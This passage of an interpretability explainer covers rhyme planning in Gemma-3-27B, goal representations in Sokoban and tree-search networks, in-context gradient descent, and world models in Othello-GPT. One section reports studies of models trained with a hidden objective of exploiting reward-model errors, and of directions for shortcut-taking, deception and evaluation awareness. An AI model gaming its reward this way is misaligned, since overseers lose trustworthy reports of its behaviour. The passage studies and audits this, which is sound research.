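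Ma and Rui then looked for the heads responsible for the handoff. Patching any single head in layers 27 to 45 at the newline had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by their attention from the newline to the last word and patched the top ones together. The top three direct at least 95% of their attention to that word, but patching all three did almost nothing. Patching the top five (L28H14, L28H15, L28H29, L30H4 and L30H5) changed the rhyme in 46% of lines.

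A head's output at the newline could differ between the two prompts for several reasons, so Ma and Rui also isolated the route from the last word through these heads. This took two runs on the "fright" prompt:

1. They replaced only the vector of "fright" with that of "fear" and recorded what the five heads then wrote at the newline.
2. They ran the unchanged prompt again and inserted only those recorded outputs.

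The rhyme now changed in 57% of lines. Replacing the whole vector at the newline had changed it in 63%, so the five heads recovered about 90% of that effect. Patching random heads had no effect, and neither did patching MLP layers at the newline. Adding more heads reduced the effect, and with 15 heads the rhyme changed in 32% of lines.

This is the most direct evidence so far that particular heads take part in preparing a later word. But it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the results varied widely between pairs. At layer 33, patching the whole newline changed the rhyme in 40% of lines for one pair and 90% for another, and the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from 48% to 78%. The share recovered by the five heads is even less certain, with an interval that extends above 100%.

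It is also unclear whether all five heads matter. Ma and Rui always added heads in order of attention, so they didn't test the fourth and fifth without the first three. The jump between three and five heads could mean that the last two cause most of the effect, or that the rhyme changes only once the signal is strong enough.

The patching also doesn't show that Gemma-3-27B needs these heads. Maar and colleagues found that the same model still planned well when they prevented later tokens from attending to the newline, and about as well when they blocked only the last word of the first line. It failed when they blocked both. The model can evidently find the rhyme in either place, like the OR gate described earlier. Ma and Rui acknowledge that further experiments are needed to establish whether the model normally reads the information at the newline, or only responds to it when someone inserts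 a different rhyme.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from changing different parts of the prompt:

| Study | Model | Position changed | Effect on the rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | Injected word ends 70% of lines |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models | Last word of line one | New rhyme about as common as normal rhyming in most |
| Maar and colleagues | Gemma2 9B, Gemma3 27B | Newline | Slightly weaker than at the last word |
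| Hanna and Ameisen | Larger Qwen-3 models | End of line one | New rhyme in about 40% of lines |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Newline | Little or none |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Newline | New rhyme in 63% of lines at the best single layer, 67% with all layers patched |
| Ma and Rui | 13 other models | Newline | Little or none |

The open-model results agree fairly well if we count only the newline. The newline matters in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B and has little or no effect in the other open models. Ma and Rui describe Gemma 3 27B as the only model with a handoff, but they didn't test the Gemma 2 family.

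The definitions of planning also differ. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because a rhyme sound at the end of the first line affects both the final word and some of the words before it. By that standard, a model can count as planning if it repeatedly attends to the word it has to rhyme with. Hanna and Ameisen also require that the line prepare for the rhyme, and they find little of this in couplets. Anthropic's result meets an even stricter standard, because the planned items were specific words and one of them shaped the sentence.

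The methods also have different weaknesses. Steering can push a model harder than its own activity would, so it may overstate what the model normally does. Patching uses values the model itself produced, but it can miss a plan the model stores in several places. Searching for features can miss a plan if none of the known features represents it.

Size is probably part of the explanation, since the negative results are clearest in small models and Claude 3.5 Haiku is much larger than the models Jacopin tested. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma2 9B uses the newline and the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Nobody has found out which difference in architecture or training is responsible.

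### Planning in grammar and code

Shorter tasks give clearer evidence of backward planning than couplets do. Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer, "accountant", requires "an". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. In its graph, features for "accountant" were active before the article and strengthened features that promote "an".

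Suppressing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely where it was correct, and strengthening them corrected many errors. Most of this influence goes through intermediate steps. The vector for "accountant" could also promote "an" directly if the two words' vectors are similar, but when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features so that only this direct effect remained, the interventions did much less. These results meet both of their conditions, although the plan covers only two words.

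Maar and colleagues found similar evidence in a question about seven keys, four of which were lost. Gemma3 27B normally answered "Now there are 3". With steering at the question mark, it wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. To test whether the verb alone could have changed the number, they added "is" to the prompt without steering. The model then never answered "1", so steering had evidently changed the planned number as well as the verb. The effect was unusually strong for this prompt, however. Across all test questions whose answer was 3, steering changed the number to 1 in only 9% of cases.

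In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) developed a test that doesn't fix in advance how far ahead the model plans. A feature counts as planning if it promotes a later token and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. They found no planning in Gemma-2-2B's response to the carrot line. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" mattered only at the last step.

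The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. While it was predicting a comma, a feature that promotes "1" was already active. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, never wrote the "1", and produced a program that failed its test. Elsewhere the model improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising within one program.

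These results suggest planning, but the test may also count cases that don't involve it. Once the model has closed the bracket, there is no place for the "1", which is enough to explain why it disappears. The feature might also represent a general need to specify how to sort, and promote "1" only as a side effect. Nainani and colleagues partly address such problems by excluding ambiguous cases from their counts, such as those where the later token already appears in the prompt.

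How far ahead a model encodes information also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models mostly encoded information about the next few tokens when following an artificial grammar, but looked further ahead when searching for a path. On short path-finding problems, the models' vectors contained about seven times as much information about a correct path they didn't take as about an unrelated one. This measures shared information, so it can't show that the model compared the two correct paths before choosing.

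### Whether the five heads only move information

The five heads in Gemma-3-27B add information at the newline that later helps the model find a rhyme for "fright". This isn't copying in the strict sense used earlier, since "fright" shouldn't be the next word after the line break, and the second line should end with a different word.

The heads could be carrying the identity of the word "fright", its sound, or a candidate for the next rhyme, such as "night". The last would be the most interesting, because the model would already have selected a target word. Ma and Rui's experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it counts every word with the right sound as a success. Ma and Rui didn't analyze the heads' OV circuits, which might show what the heads write.

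The attention pattern and the path patching both fit the idea that the heads only move information. The top three heads attend almost entirely to the first rhyme word, and the tested signal came from that word's vector. Earlier layers could have computed the sound at that position before the heads moved it. The "night" and "light" experiment suggests that the newline in Gemma3 27B can also hold some information about a particular word, but other components may have put it there. MLP layers after the five heads could also turn a sound into a candidate word. The failure of MLP patching doesn't exclude this, because the output of those layers could still change when Ma and Rui patched the heads.

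One test would be to patch the five heads between first lines that have the same rhyme but normally lead to different final words. If the patch changed the final word to the one the other line normally leads to, the heads would be carrying more than a sound. So far, the evidence supports only the claim that they move information about the rhyme to a place where later tokens can use it. No experiment has shown that they choose the word or adapt the rest of the line to it.

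## Goals inside a network

A rhyme that a model prepares before it writes a line is a goal of a kind, but it stops mattering once the line is finished. People also speak of goals that last much longer, and it is easy to take evidence for one kind as evidence for another. The word can mean any of these:

- An output target is something the model is about to produce, such as a word that rhymes with "fright".
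- A stated goal comes from the prompt, for example an instruction to reach a certain square in a maze. With another prompt, the model pursues something else.
- A trained-in goal comes from training with rewards. A network that earned reward for pushing boxes onto targets will push boxes onto targets without anyone asking.
- A lasting objective is one that the model carries from situation to situation, including situations unlike its training.

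Goal formation is the process by which trained-in goals and lasting objectives arise. A mechanism for following instructions doesn't explain this process, because when a network follows instructions, its goal comes from the prompt.

### A thermostat and an attention head

A goal representation is an internal state that specifies an outcome and steers behaviour towards it, so that changing the state changes the outcome pursued. A thermostat's setting meets this definition. If it is set to 20 °C, the device switches the heating on and off to reach that temperature, even after someone opens a window. Turning the dial to 23 °C brings the room to 23 °C instead. So a system can have a goal in this sense without any plan or understanding. However, a thermostat is not an example of goal formation, because a person chose the setting.

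An attention head that "minimises prediction error" is a weak candidate for having a goal. Training shapes the head by minimising prediction error, but an ordinary induction head contains no state that represents low error. After K M P Q R K, it promotes M, even if the text has stopped repeating itself and promoting M makes the prediction worse. It has no equivalent of the thermostat's correction for the open window. A head would come closer to having a goal if it measured errors within the prompt and adjusted its predictions to reduce them, and some researchers think attention layers do this.

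### A network that plans in Sokoban

The clearest case of a goal learned in training comes from a network with no attention heads. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one stands on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens actions that lead to reward. Nobody programmed it to look ahead. The network is convolutional, which means it applies the same small filters at every square, and recurrent, which means it feeds its internal state back into itself several times before each move.

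That state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. In 59 of them, the path channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the player will later move from there in a particular direction. Before the network pushes a box down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had used probes to find plans in this kind of network, but editing the channels gives better control. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the box channels to indicate a different move, the network made that move 86.3% of the time. Edits to the player channels worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved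 by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%.

The filters that connect the channels show how the network builds a plan:

1. Some filters detect boxes and targets and start short paths next to them.
2. Others extend these paths square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The extension filters pass these back along the path and erase it, so that an alternative can grow.
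4. If two paths compete for the same box, they suppress each other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they made the extension filters 1.4 times as strong. They found the same kinds of filters in four other networks trained from different starting weights.

They also argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term from 2019 for a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal search. Its goal differs slightly from the reward. The network lost 0.1 points for every step in training, so it should assign more value to shorter paths, but its path channels don't encode length. It usually takes the shorter path because that path connects box and target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths.

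This is strong evidence for a learned plan that controls behaviour. It is less clear that the network represents a goal the way the thermostat does. The edits changed the next move, but the aim of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the filters that start paths at the target squares, and no single number sets that aim as the thermostat's dial does.

The mechanism only loosely resembles the heads described earlier. An extension filter moves information by a fixed distance, as a previous-token head does. But it never searches the grid for a match, which is the essential step in induction.

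### Heads that work backwards from a stated goal

A small transformer that finds paths in trees uses attention heads much like those for copying and induction. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained it on random trees with 16 nodes. Each prompt lists a tree's edges in random order, then names a goal node and the root, and the model has to output the path from root to goal. The model, which has six layers with one head each, found the whole path in 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

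Suppose the edges include 1→4, 4→7 and 7→9, the root is 1 and the goal is 9. The next node on the path should be 4. The model works backwards:

1. In the first layer, the head copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position of the 9 in 7→9 also holds "7". The model also copies the goal, 9, to the last position.
2. In the second layer, the head at the last position looks for the edge that ends in 9 and copies its start, 7.
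3. In the third layer, the head looks for the edge that ends in 7 and copies its start, 4.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that step back "deduction heads". An induction head completes A B … A with B, while a deduction head completes A B … B with A. Both depend on an earlier head that has recorded the preceding token at each position. An induction head uses the recorded token to find a match (K-composition), whereas a deduction head matches the token at the position and copies the recorded one (V-composition). Each further step also involves Q-composition, because the next head uses the node that the previous head wrote as its query.

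The evidence comes from causal scrubbing. If the head in the third layer writes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between trees that have the same node in that place. Swapping outputs this way preserved nearly all of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges, the most that five layers of deduction heads can cover. On longer paths, the description still fitted the first four layers, but not the heads in the last two. The model handles these paths partly by working backwards from other nodes in parallel, at other token positions, and then merging the pieces. It also has a cruder fallback that checks which children of the current node are dead ends.

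So heads that copy and match can support a goal stated in the prompt, and the vector for "9" at the last position is close to a goal representation. But the model has no preference for 9. It will work back from whatever node the prompt names, and the training task did not reward keeping a goal from one prompt to the next.

### Gradient descent inside attention layers

Networks learn by gradient descent, which changes their weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) proposed that attention layers can carry out such steps while the network reads a prompt. The steps improve a small temporary model that exists only in the activations, while the network's weights stay fixed.

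Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the question is which y belongs to x = 4. Let the temporary model be y = wx. Its error on the examples is

E(w) = ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)²

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives w = η Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, and the prediction for a new x is therefore

ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

An attention head without softmax computes exactly this if x is its query, the xᵢ are its keys and the yᵢ its values. With η = 0.05, w becomes 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, and the prediction for x = 4 is 5.6. A second step raises w to 1.82 and the prediction to 7.28, closer to the right answer of 8.

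The 2022 paper also suggested that induction could be a special case. To see how, let x in the formula be the current token, each xᵢ an earlier token, and yᵢ the token that followed it. If different tokens have vectors at right angles to each other, xᵢ · x is zero unless xᵢ and x are the same token. After K M P Q R K, the sum therefore contains only M, which followed the first K.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the idea to models that had learned only to predict the next item in a sequence. The sequences came from simple simulated systems in which each state determines the next. To fit a temporary model to such data, an attention layer needs each item and its successor at the same position. After training, a probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the output of the first layer. This is the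 job that a previous-token head does in the induction circuit.

These constructions leave out softmax, which real language models use. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, showed how heads with softmax can get around this by working in pairs. They trained one-layer models on regression problems with 40 examples each. Every head ended up with just two important numbers, ω in its QK circuit and μ in its OV circuit, and the model's prediction was

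ŷ = Σₕ μₕ Σᵢ yᵢ softmaxᵢ(ωₕ xᵢ · x)

In a model with two heads, one had ω ≈ 0.13 and μ ≈ 3.5, and the other had the same values with negative signs. When ω is this small, the attention weight on example i is roughly

(1 + ω (xᵢ − x̄) · x) / L

where L is the number of examples and x̄ is their average x. Each head thus attends almost equally to all the examples, with a slight tilt. Because the two heads have opposite signs, the equal parts cancel when the model adds their outputs, while the tilts reinforce each other:

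ŷ ≈ (2μω / L) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄) · x

This is one step of gradient descent with the average of the inputs subtracted. A single head can't cancel the equal part. In that case, He and colleagues found that the head learned a less accurate method, which averages the answers of similar examples. Models with more than two heads learned nearly the same predictor as the pair. In one model with four heads, two shared the negative role and one did nothing.

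Whether such a model has a goal depends on how we interpret the mathematics. It reduces an error defined on the prompt, so it adapts in a way that a plain induction head doesn't. But the weights fix the error measure, and the model never represents it as something that could take another value. One step of gradient descent is also just a weighted sum, which we could describe without mentioning an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly say that regression within a prompt isn't agentic behaviour.

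It is also doubtful whether ordinary language models work this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that most of the supporting experiments trained models directly on the kind of regression problem used to test them. The hand-built versions would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to be zero, and far fewer of LLaMA-7B's weights are close to zero. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas LLaMA's predictions changed when the same eight examples were reordered. LLaMA also behaved differently when given examples in the prompt than when fine-tuned on them.

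The argument from order rules out an exact match between learning from a prompt and batch gradient descent, but some heads could still approximate a gradient descent step while others respond to order. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the evidence for this mechanism as overwhelming for simple learning problems but very limited for complex ones, and calls for better ways to distinguish it from other forms of in-context learning.

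### A language model in a grid world

Among pretrained language models, researchers have most closely studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for how it pursues goals stated in the prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave it text maps of grids with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door, it always succeeded. When there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, in which case an association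 from training was competing with the goal in the prompt.

They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations. A nonlinear probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On average, it placed the player and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was worse at locating walls. The model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map 82.5% of the time. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model often pursued the goal using an inaccurate map. However, the real map predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one in nearly every condition, so the probe doesn't show very accurately what the model acts on.

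Another decoder predicted the next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 42% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% of the time afterward. It predicted five-move sequences better before the reasoning, but even then it was right only 7.3% of the time. That is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing, but it is weak evidence of a plan compared with Sokoban's path channels.

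The causal evidence is weaker still. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids where the player or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they patched all layers at once, and only at the grid tokens or just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the tokens where probes could decode the map had no effect on the moves. A plausible explanation is that the model keeps retrieving the goal from the prompt, as retrieval heads do with other facts, and so doesn't depend on a copy elsewhere.

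Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed up on the same model in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, comparing edits to its activations with edits to its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at many points and forced the model to choose a move. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and almost always before the text stated a decision. When they combined one situation with the beginning of the reasoning from another, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that suited the inserted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had chosen in the actual situation. Pushing the activations in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more than a random direction did. Replacing the whole state of the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in 20.8% of cases.

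Okcu and colleagues chose the site for these edits because a probe there could measure how settled the model's choice was, rather than which move it had chosen. The failure to steer the model is therefore weak evidence about whether some other site holds the chosen move. The success of the text edits is more informative. A model that writes out its reasoning can store its current aim in the text, where later tokens can attend to it.

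### Objectives that training puts into language models

Lasting objectives are harder to study because researchers rarely know what objective to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving a language model an objective they chose, which was to exploit errors in reward models. A reward model scores answers in place of human judges during training. They first trained the language model on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of these errors.

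The model also began to exploit the other five, which this later training had never rewarded. It even exploited new errors described in the prompt. For example, after reading a news article about reward models that give higher scores to answers with code blocks, it put an unnecessary code block into an answer about solar panels. A set of 47 separate habits wouldn't explain this, so the result is good evidence that the model had learned something more general, roughly "do what reward models like". It is also one of the few cases in which researchers have watched a goal form under controlled conditions.

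Marks and colleagues count a model as having an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including new ones. This definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally. Lindsey and colleagues looked for such a representation by tracing attribution graphs in a model with a hidden objective of exploiting biases in reward models. They found features for these biases among the mechanisms that produced the model's odd behaviour, and these mechanisms were tied to its representation of the assistant character it plays. Anthropic later found a feature for exploiting such biases in an open replication, but couldn't say whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't already know the hidden objective.

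Researchers have also looked for signs of preference and reward in models without an artificial objective. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used a probe to identify a direction in the activations of Gemma-3-27B that predicts how strongly the model prefers one task to another. The predictions correlated with the model's choices at 0.87, and at 0.83 for topics left out of the probe's training. Harmless tasks scored higher than harmful ones along this direction when the model played its usual assistant, and lower when it played an evil character. The model's representation of what is desirable thus seems to depend on the character it plays, which would make it a poor candidate for an objective that persists across all situations.

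Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem and found that fewer than 1% of the coordinates in the model's vectors were enough. They call these "value neurons", by analogy with the brain. Zeroing the top 1% in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over four choices of layer, while zeroing random coordinates left it at 74.6%. Factual recall hardly changed. Another small group of coordinates tracked whether each step of the reasoning had made success more or less likely.

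Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen coordinates may overlap with ones that have unusually large values, and zeroing those could damage reasoning for unrelated reasons. The coordinates could also predict success without helping the model pursue it, just as a thermometer tracks the temperature without controlling it. To show that they help the model pursue success, researchers would have to raise the predicted value of one approach to a problem and see whether the model switched to it.

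*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measured related signals during training, as a model learned to earn reward without properly doing its task. These were directions for taking shortcuts, for deception and for awareness of being evaluated. This approach could show when such tendencies appear, although a direction that grows along with a behaviour need not cause it. Anthropic's *persona selection model* holds that training mostly refines a character the network simulates, but leaves open whether training also gives the network goals of its own beyond producing plausible text.

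### Whether goals can be measured objectively

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which goal a system has. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that anyone can measure this objectively. Their example is a mouse that heads for a piece of cheese. Its goal might be to get that piece, to get any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and they argue that we can always split a goal into finer versions. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating a goal as a description that helps an observer predict behaviour. Several descriptions can be equally useful, so a measurement shows how well a description fits the system rather than revealing a property inside it.

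They think looking inside a system doesn't help, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and used a classifier to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They add that a goal can lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be seeking cheese without representing cheese.

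The experiment is the weakest part of the case. A network's weights determine what it does, so if two networks do different things, the difference must be in the weights, even if a particular classifier can't find it. Multiple implementations needn't prevent researchers from identifying what a network does either. Researchers can establish that a head performs induction even though induction has at least two designs, one with K-composition and one with a pointer to a position.

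Interventions can also settle many cases where two descriptions of a goal are hard to tell apart. If we replace the cheese with another food, a mouse that wants cheese will behave differently from one that wants to stop being hungry. If no possible change would separate two descriptions, it hardly matters which we choose. Arghal and colleagues give another reason to look inside an agent. An agent with a wrong map can act sensibly towards its goal and still fail, and judged by behaviour alone, it would seem not to be pursuing a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

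Their point about the yellow object is harder to dismiss. An intervention could show that the mouse's internal state specifies "yellow", but whether the mouse is seeking cheese also depends on what is yellow in its surroundings. Similarly, a model that seeks high scores and one that seeks to be helpful could be impossible to tell apart as long as only helpful answers score well. Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research suggesting that mouse brains track progress through a task without explicitly representing its end. If some networks work like that, they could reliably reach an outcome without containing any state that specifies it, and a search for a goal representation would find nothing.

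## Causal simulation inside a network

A network can pursue a goal more flexibly if it can work out what each possible action would lead to. One way to do this is to run a causal simulation of the system it acts on. A causal simulation has to meet three requirements:

- The network represents the state of the system, such as which dominoes in a row are standing.
- It has an update rule, which gives the next state from the current one and whatever happens to it.
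- Its answers are right under interventions, meaning changes that someone makes from outside, and not only for events like those it has observed.

Suppose ten dominoes stand in a row and someone pushes the first. A model that has read many stories about dominoes can recall that they all fall. A static map would contain the position of each domino but not the effect of a push. A model that tracks state could keep a list of fallen dominoes as the text reports them. None of these abilities is enough to work out what happens if someone removes the fifth domino before the push and leaves a wide gap. A causal simulation would correctly predict that dominoes 1 to 4 fall and 6 to 10 stay up.

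A model can predict accurately without meeting the third requirement. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause one. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) makes the general point that a model trained only on observations of a system can predict it well without capturing what would happen under other actions, unless the data include interventions or further assumptions narrow down the possibilities.

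Researchers more often ask whether a network has a "world model", a term they use in stronger and weaker senses. Quanta Magazine compares a world model to a snow globe, a miniature of the environment in which an AI system can try out decisions before acting. This stronger sense is close to causal simulation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can read the state of the world from the network's internal vectors. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases, and they call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the same state directly from the input. They leave the effects of actions to future work. A world model in this weaker sense meets the first requirement but may not meet the other two.

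### A grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4-by-4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1 8B only a random walk on this grid, a long list in which each word is a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the word before. After enough of the walk, the model gave most of its probability to valid next steps. Its internal vectors also changed. When the researchers averaged the late-layer vectors for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most, the 16 points formed the grid.

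To measure this, they added up the squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

energy = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,  over all neighbours i and j

This "energy" fell as the walk got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. The researchers concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that this allows it to predict valid steps.

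*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) proposes a simpler explanation. Every step in the walk is valid, so if "bird" once followed "apple", an induction circuit that predicts "bird" after "apple" is predicting a valid step. As the walk gets longer, the circuit finds several words that have followed "apple" and can divide the probability among them.

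Ablations support this. The model normally gave about 90% of its probability to valid steps. Zeroing the top 32 induction heads reduced this to about 40%, and zeroing the top 32 previous-token heads reduced it to about 30%. Zeroing random heads left it near 85%. The grid in the plot disappeared when the previous-token heads were zeroed, but not when the induction heads were.

Arditi argues that the previous-token heads produce the grid as a side effect. They add information about the preceding word, which in this walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, this gives roughly

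new vector = own vector + average of the neighbours' vectors

One round of this mixing turned 16 random vectors into a recognisable grid. To see why, suppose the original vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles, so any two have a cosine similarity of 0. After mixing, the similarity is 0.4 between two neighbours in the middle of the grid, 0.1 between two diagonal words there, and still 0 between words in opposite corners. Neighbours end up close together although no step uses the layout of the whole grid.

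The toy calculation doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, even though previous-token heads work from the start of the text. The grid may also be more than a side effect. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, by jackransome, describes a small replication that removed three directions containing most of the grid. The probability of valid steps fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions had no such effect. However, the three grid directions probably also carry information about which word came before, which induction heads need to find a match. Removing them could therefore hurt predictions even if the model doesn't use the grid itself.

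A better test is a task that copying can't solve. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) followed the random walk with examples of a rule, such as going from each word to the one two squares below it. Those two words are never adjacent in the walk. Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters reached at most about 40% accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some of them exceeded 75%, so those models could learn the rule but mostly couldn't apply it to the map in their vectors. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, frontier models from 2025 that write out their reasoning, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

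The open models did poorly even on ordinary next steps when a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the answer, even though the grid was just as clear in their vectors as before. This fits Arditi's account, because the induction heads now had a formatting marker to match instead of the last word of the walk.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found a similar gap in other spatial tasks. Probes explained at most about 40% of the variation in the spatial quantities. The representations were mostly specific to one task and only weakly connected to the model's decisions.

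So a map in a model's vectors can be weak evidence of a world model. A table of which words follow each other in the walk already contains the grid's layout, and previous-token heads build something like that table whatever the text is about. Li and colleagues similarly point out that simple counts of which words occur together in ordinary text contain a rough linear model of geography, so a probe that finds one in a language model may be detecting a pattern already in the data.

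### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known world model is in Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being given the board. Copying can't explain its predictions, because nobody plays on the same square twice. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change colour.

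*Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that probes could read the board from the network's vectors, and that editing this representation changed the predicted moves to match. The probes had to be nonlinear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced this to the labels, because the network represents a piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes work when the pieces are labeled this way, and adding a vector is enough to change a piece's owner in the network's representation.

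Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, compared such edits with the same edits in an ordinary program that simulates the game. After 20 moves, they changed the colour of one piece in both. They then measured whether the network's predictions moved towards the legal moves on the edited board:

edit index = (distance to old result − distance to new result) / (sum of both distances)

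The index is +1 if the prediction matches the edited board and −1 if it matches the original. They used two kinds of edit. Steering pushes the network's vectors until a probe reads the new board. Overwriting replaces the vectors at one layer with those that a second small network predicts for the new board. They repeated this for simpler versions of Othello and for a world of two moving discs, which the network sees as a single row of pixels:

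| Environment | Probe score, raw input | Probe score, trained network | Best steering | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.79 | 0.98 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Simpler placement, pieces flip | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Simpler placement, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Moving discs | 0.31 | 0.87 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

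In standard Othello, the edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. This is good evidence on the third requirement, since the network can't have memorised the legal moves for boards that never occur. With standard placement and no flips, probes recovered the board perfectly but edits had no effect. In that version, each square always gets the same colour, so the network never needs to represent colour separately from position.

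The disc example shows another way that a network can leave a readable state unused. The network seems to predict the next image by shifting its recent ones, without computing where the discs are. Overwriting works because it inserts a rough version of the next image. Brodjian and colleagues reasoned that a network keeps only the information its predictions require, so they trained another one to predict the scene from a viewpoint not given in advance. Training on these more varied predictions made the network's internal state more like a simulator's, and raised the better steering score from +0.21 to +0.55 for a version with eight pixels.

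### How Othello-GPT computes the board

These edits show that the predicted moves depend on the represented board, but they don't show what update rule the network uses to get from one board to the next. A transformer can't easily apply the latest move to the previous board. Othello-GPT completes its board about halfway through its eight layers. The earlier layers, which start computing the next board, can't use the finished one because attention gives them access only to the output of lower layers at earlier positions.

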